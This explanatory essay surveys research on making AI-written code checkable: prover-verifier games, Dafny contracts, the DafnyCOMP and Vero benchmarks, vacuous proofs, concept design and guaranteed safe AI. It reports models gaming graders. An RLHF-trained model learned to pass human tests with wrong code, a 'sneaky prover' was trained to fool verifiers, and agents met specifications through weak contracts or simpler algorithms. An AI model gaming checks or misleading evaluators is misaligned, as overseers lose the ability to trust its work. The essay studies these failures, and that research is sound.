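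Over the rounds of training, human checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. By the end, people could judge its solutions as well as they could before the training began. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

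Training the helpful prover to give answers that were easier to check improved its accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues may not have found the best settings, but they suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a copy of the model that wrote the code would be a poor grader for training readable code.

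Kim and Lee largely avoided the loss of accuracy by training two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite those solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also did not let the model in the ordinary game reason separately before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

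A similar division might suit code, with one agent writing a working program and another reorganising it for readers. A translator of school mathematics only has to keep the final number the same to preserve the answer, whereas a reorganised program has to behave like the original for every input. An equivalence checker can prove this for digital logic. For most software, a team would have to rely on tests, which would miss many of the mistakes that reorganising introduces.

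Researchers have done less to apply the game itself to code. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends it to several provers and verifiers, and gives programs paired with their specifications as an example of what the verifiers could check. Checking code also involves more than the mathematics experiment measured. Kirchner and colleagues note that people who read a program may need to trace how it runs, find its bugs or summarise its purpose.

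### Code that only looks clear

The main objection to all these rewards is that a model may learn what persuades the grader instead of what helps a reader. Here is a made-up function that would look good to most graders:

```python
def discounted_total(order):
    """Return the total after discount. Does not change the order."""
    order.total -= order.discount
    return order.total
```

The function is short and has a sensible name, a comment and no branches. If the total is 100 and the discount is 10, it correctly returns 90. But contrary to its comment, it changes the order, so a second call returns 80. A reward for comments and short functions would favour this code, just as agents can lower their erosion score by splitting a long function at arbitrary points.

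The best evidence that models learn to exploit human graders of code comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The researchers trained a model on human approval, then had people evaluate its programs by writing tests. The trained model's programs often passed these tests but were wrong. Its pass rate on the problem set's original tests was only 26.8%, substantially lower than before training. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, both versions of the model wrote a faulty program, but evaluators easily found the error in the original model's version because it was divided into clear parts.

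This model learned to get approval with code that was harder to read, which is not quite what the objection predicts. Nobody had rewarded it for clarity, and doing so might have removed that tactic. But the experiment shows that training on people's approval can make a model better at getting approval without improving its code.

One response is to keep improving the grader, as the sneaky role does. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new provers to fool them. The attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded against one of the larger verifiers within the training time allowed, but a smaller one remained vulnerable for several more rounds. People who write FrontierCode tasks do something similar by hand when they try to pass with a bad solution, but a model in training will make far more attempts than they can.

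Developers can also withhold the reward from any program that fails its tests, so the clean but useless program in the earlier example would earn nothing. Kadam found that methods based on code-checking programs preserved correctness mainly when they included such a condition. However, it can make training less effective. The prover-verifier game trained less well when the prover received a flat penalty for every solution that didn't suit its role, however convincing. The discount function would also pass if the tests called it only once.

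As a further safeguard, people who played no part in the training can judge the results. In the mathematics experiment, such readers confirmed that the solutions had become easier to check. Robeyns and Aitchison also used human reviewers, but asked them only which of two programs seemed better. A reviewer could easily prefer the discount function to a clumsier one that works. A developer would also need many verdicts to detect a small change in quality, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes in METR's study.

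Asking readers to predict what a program will do gives a more objective result than asking for their opinion. A reader who believes the comment in the discount function will predict that a second call returns 90, and running the code will show that the comment misled them. The evidence for this approach is indirect. In both the mathematics and the RLHF experiments, researchers compared people's judgments with known answers or independent tests, which showed that people were being misled. None of the training experiments described here rewarded a model for writing code whose behaviour readers could predict.

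Such a reward could use a small model as the reader, as the prover-verifier game did, with people checking a sample of its predictions. Its usefulness would depend largely on the questions. A reader asked only about the first call would correctly predict 90 and miss the fault. The comment is a claim about every call and every order, and no set of sample questions can cover them all.

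## Contracts and proofs at the boundaries between parts

A contract states what must be true of a part's inputs and what will then be true of its outputs. Like the comment in the discount function, it covers every use of the part, but it is precise enough for a program to check against every possible input. If a proof shows that every part satisfies its contract, a reviewer can read the contracts instead of the code, as long as the contracts specify the right behavior.

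### How a verifier uses contracts

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes `requires` before a condition that callers must meet and `ensures` before a result that the function guarantees. This made-up program finds out whether a list contains a number. It sorts the list and then runs a binary search, which looks at the middle item and discards half of the list each time:

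```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)

method Search(r: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)
  requires Sorted(r)
  ensures found <==> x in r

method Contains(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> x in s
{
  var r := Sort(s);
  found := Search(r, x);
}
```

(`Sorted` means that no item is smaller than the one before it, and `<==>` means "exactly when". The code inside `Sort` and `Search` is left out.)

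The verifier checks each method separately. For `Search`, it assumes that the list is in order. If the middle item is smaller than x, so is everything to its left, and the search can discard that half. For `Contains`, the verifier must show that the list passed to `Search` is in order, which follows from the contract of `Sort`. It doesn't use the code inside `Sort`, so a programmer can switch to a faster sorting algorithm without proving `Contains` again. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) notes that verification can scale because the verifier uses only a method's contract when checking code outside that method.

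The verifier also has to show that `Contains` gives the right answer, but it can't. `Search` answers correctly about r, but the question was about s, and the contract of `Sort` doesn't connect the two lists. The verifier must allow for every routine that meets that contract, including one that always returns an empty list, which would make `Contains` answer "no" to every question.

One more line in the contract of `Sort` repairs this:

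```dafny
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts copies. For the list 3, 1, 3, the contract now allows only 1, 3, 3. The two lists contain the same numbers, so the answer about r is also correct for s.

The verifier reported the problem in `Contains`, although the fault was in the contract of `Sort`. It found the fault only because `Contains` needed the missing guarantee. `Contains` would still work if the sorting routine dropped the second 3, so checking that caller alone would never reveal a contract that failed to preserve the number of copies of each value.

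*DafnyCert* (2026) gives a more direct test. To show that a contract is weak, it supplies a second implementation that also meets the contract, and an input on which the two implementations give different outputs. For the first version of `Sort`, these could be the empty-list routine and almost any input. To show that a contract is strong, it builds a small program that Dafny can verify only if the contract allows at most one output for each input. The repaired contract is strong in this sense, because a collection of whole numbers has only one ascending order. But a contract that mistakenly requires descending order is just as strong. A contract can also be weak on purpose, as when a route planner may return any of several equally short routes.

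Experts also write contracts that are too weak. *DafnyCert* cites an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug let an incorrect implementation pass verification. IronFleet, a verified distributed system, carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require it to. The refund that a customer could receive nine times is the same kind of fault. If the Service layer's contract allowed three payment requests per call, a verifier could prove a limit of nine for Runtime. It would reject a limit of one, but only if someone had thought to write that limit into Runtime's contract.

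### Contracts that have to fit together

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write contracts for programs made of several functions. They took Python solutions to programming puzzles, kept those with a cyclomatic complexity above 5, and chained two to five together so that each function's output became the next one's input. They made 1,200 chains that passed their tests. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains into Dafny piece by piece, and 564 of the translations passed the verifier.

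The researchers kept 300 of these programs for their benchmark, DafnyCOMP. They deleted the contract of every function and asked 13 models to write new ones. Each program had passed the verifier with its original contracts, so at least one suitable set existed.

| Model | Verified in one attempt | Verified within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.67% | 7.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.33% | 3.33% |
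| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 1.00% |
| Each of the other nine | 0.33% or less | 0.67% or less |

The paper reports an average of 3.69%, but the eight-attempt figures in its results average about 1.3%. Nearly all the models could write valid Dafny, so syntax was not the obstacle. A program passed as long as the verifier accepted it, which doesn't show that its contracts were strong.

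Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures. In 39% of them, a contract was good enough for its own function but not for the next one. One model omitted the guarantee "the result is at least 0" from the contract of a correct function that adds up a number's digits. A digit sum is never negative, but the verifier could use only the contract, which allowed negative results. The next function required an input of at least 0, so the proof of the whole program failed. The first version of `Sort` had the same fault.

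In another 22% of failures, the code and the claims about it disagreed. One model generated an assertion that 0 is greater than or equal to 1. In 14%, the model failed to maintain an argument that has to hold at every step of a loop or recursion. The rest were timeouts, grammatical errors and other problems.

The researchers compare these scores with those on DafnyBench, an older benchmark of mostly single-function programs, of which models had verified about 68%, and attribute the gap to the architecture of language models. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the benchmarks differ in more than the number of functions. DafnyBench removes the hints inside functions but leaves the contracts in place. The best single model later reached about 89% on DafnyBench, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

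Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs whose calls branch instead of forming a chain to the conference version of their paper. In that version, the best model verified only 2% of the chains within eight attempts.

One remedy is to let an agent revise earlier contracts. In *SpecAgent* (2026), when a proof fails, the agent identifies which earlier contract may have been too weak, strengthens it, and updates the functions that depend on it, as a person would after seeing `Contains` fail.

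### Verified software in 2026

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) said he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It does not matter if a model invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof. He expected the difficulty to move to defining what the software should do.

Agents have since become much better at finding the proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 projects, each with several modules, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. People had fixed the modules, the interfaces and 2,705 specifications. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects and proved 87.3% of the specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight projects and was often still writing proofs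 when time ran out.

Specifications that involved more than one module were hardly more likely to fail than others. The hardest ones, which failed 47% of the time, required an output to account for all the relevant inputs, much as a sorted list must have the same elements as the original. So GPT-5.5 could often prove that a program with many parts met its specifications when people had supplied them. DafnyCOMP asked models to supply the contracts themselves, which Vero doesn't test.

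In five cases, agents avoided a difficult proof by replacing the original algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The new code was correct but less efficient, since the specifications set no limit on running time.

Other projects prove one property of a whole program. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs would not crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about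 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Reviewers don't need to read the 180 million lines of proof if the checker accepts them, but they do have to read the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library can meet the specification and still return wrong answers.

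A team verifying xv6, a small operating system, also used many Claude agents in parallel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the team reports 1.6 million lines of proof and says it doesn't fully trust even the contracts of individual functions. If agents write contracts that conflict, the proof of the main theorem about the whole system fails, so people only have to get that theorem and its assumptions right. But a maintainer who wants to understand one part of the system still depends on that part's contract, and proving the main theorem doesn't make that contract readable.

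Agents can also move verified software from one proof system to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, to Lean in six weeks.

### Proofs of almost nothing

If an agent writes the contract as well as the code, its code can pass verification because the contract guarantees very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured this by running Claude Opus 4.7 in an earlier system for generating Dafny code. On a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause. Dafny proved that they would finish and would not read outside a list, but it proved nothing about their results.

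The earlier system was not built to produce full contracts. Its prompt put the expected results in test statements, which Dafny assumes are true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The mistake was reporting "verified" as a single number.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which every contract has to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of at least 0. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would still be verified.

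A team can catch such a mistake by testing the specification instead of the code. The team gives the specification a wrong answer, such as 0 for that list, and checks that it is rejected. This takes only a few examples with known answers, but it finds only the gaps those examples expose.

Some AI-written specifications are true of every program, so proving them provides no information about the software. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* mentions properties of the form "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true", which is a law of logic.

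GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, is meant to keep people in charge of the specification. A team writes its requirements in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." An agent asks about unclear cases, and two people must approve the answers. The kit turns what it can into contracts for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and uses tests for the rest. If the contracts contradict one another, the question goes back to the team.

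The translation into a contract can still go wrong. Suppose the contract for the admin rule covers the function that creates new tokens but not the one that renews old ones. A former administrator could then keep renewing a token without violating the contract. The team approved a sentence about all tokens, but a member who can't read Verus might not notice that the contract is narrower.

### Independent concepts joined by rules

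Another approach removes most connections between parts, so that fewer contracts have to fit together. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) builds a program from "concepts", each of which provides one thing a user would recognise, such as passwords, comments or upvotes. No concept may refer to any other, which is stricter than OpenAI's linter rule limiting which layers may import which. Separate rules, called synchronizations, start an action in one concept when an action occurs in another.

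One example is registration on a website. The User concept stores names and email addresses, and the Password concept stores passwords. In the first version, one rule created a user as soon as someone asked to register, and another then set the password. If the person chose an unacceptable password, the second step failed, but the user already existed. When the person tried again with an acceptable one, the program rejected the name as already taken.

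Both concepts had behaved exactly as specified, and the mistake was in the rules. The program records which rule caused each action, so Meng and Jackson could find the few that were involved. They gave these to a language model with a description of the problem. The model proposed checking the password first, which changed the registration rule to this (in shortened form):

```
sync Registration
when {
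  Web/request: [ method: "register"; username: ?name ]
  Password/validate: [] => [ valid: true ] }
then { User/register: [ name: ?name ] }
```

The rule now waits for both a request to register and a successful password check before it creates the user with the name from the request. The repair changed this rule and added new ones that check passwords and report bad ones, but it didn't change either concept.

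As a case study, Meng and Jackson built the server for a blogging site that programmers have implemented more than 100 times to compare tools. They wrote one version by hand, and it passed the standard tests. They then had a language model generate another, one concept at a time. Almost every concept worked on the first attempt. The rules took several rounds, and some were missing. One missing rule should have stopped users from deleting other people's comments, but the standard tests don't check for this.

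Meng and Jackson found code that broke the intended boundaries in three conventional versions of the same site. For example, the part that handled articles read user data directly. They had not yet compared the versions systematically. They also acknowledge that spreading behaviour over many small rules makes it harder to see everything that follows from one request.

Nothing in this method is proved, and the concepts are mostly described informally. But some guarantees about a single concept still hold when concepts are combined, because rules can only trigger a concept's actions. If the Password concept on its own never accepts a wrong password, no rule can make it accept one. Guarantees that involve several concepts, including the one about deleting comments, depend on the rules, so a reviewer has to read the rules as carefully as a contract and notice when one is missing.

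### What contracts cost, and what they leave out

*Dafny* (2014), an introduction to the language of that name, explains that verification replaces the task of writing correct code with that of writing correct annotations, on the assumption that annotations are shorter and more direct. This holds for sorting, where two lines of annotation cover an algorithm of any length. It also holds for lean-zip, a compression program in Lean described by Lorica (2026) in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*. The program's central guarantee is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

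Many rules in ordinary software have no such summary. A complete contract for calculating income tax has to include every band, rate and exception, so it will be about as long as the code and as easy to get wrong. Xu and colleagues note that specifications are often comparable in size to the implementation. In Vero, 743 functions had 2,705 specifications, an average of about 3.6 each. Reading contracts instead of code may save a reviewer little time, except where the code is long because it has to be fast.

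Short contracts leave out some requirements. A program that "compresses" data by returning it unchanged would meet lean-zip's central guarantee. One specification in Vero requires a new bank account to start with a balance of zero, but on its own it would allow a function that opens the account and deletes everyone else's. Ye and colleagues therefore constrained each function with several specifications.

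Even a complete contract covers only the effects included in the verifier's model. CompCert's processor model once put no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, though real instructions can hold only a limited number of bits. A compiler could therefore meet the specification with an instruction the processor can't represent. A perfect proof about the wiring diagram of Thompson's tone circuit would not have covered the influence of its unconnected cells.

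Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They also consider AI very effective at finding bugs through formal methods. A model can reveal a real fault even if it is incomplete, but it must be complete to rule faults out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this method to the behaviour of AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

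In a hypothetical AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might allow a dangerously low level at most once in ten million hours. The verifier would have to prove that the system meets that limit in every situation the model covers. But if the model left out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the proof could be valid and the patient still in danger.

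Critics of such plans object that the world is too complicated to model this well, and that proof is hard even where the model is good. Chip designers have decades of experience with proof and a precise description of what they are building. They can prove that a single unit, such as the division circuit, is correct, but they still rely on simulation to test a complete design.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge technical challenges in all three components and suggest ways to tackle them. They also argue that the main alternatives are inadequate. Society already holds critical infrastructure to strict safety standards, and they think AI systems that become equally critical should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to supply the evidence of safety.

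That is a good reason to ask for a guarantee, but it doesn't show that anyone can provide one. The proofs of 2026 weaken the objection that proofs take too much work, since agents can now write millions of lines of proof that people never have to read. They do much less to answer the objection about the model. Anthropic and Theorem could rely on a published definition of every instruction their processor executes, but no comparable definition exists for a patient.
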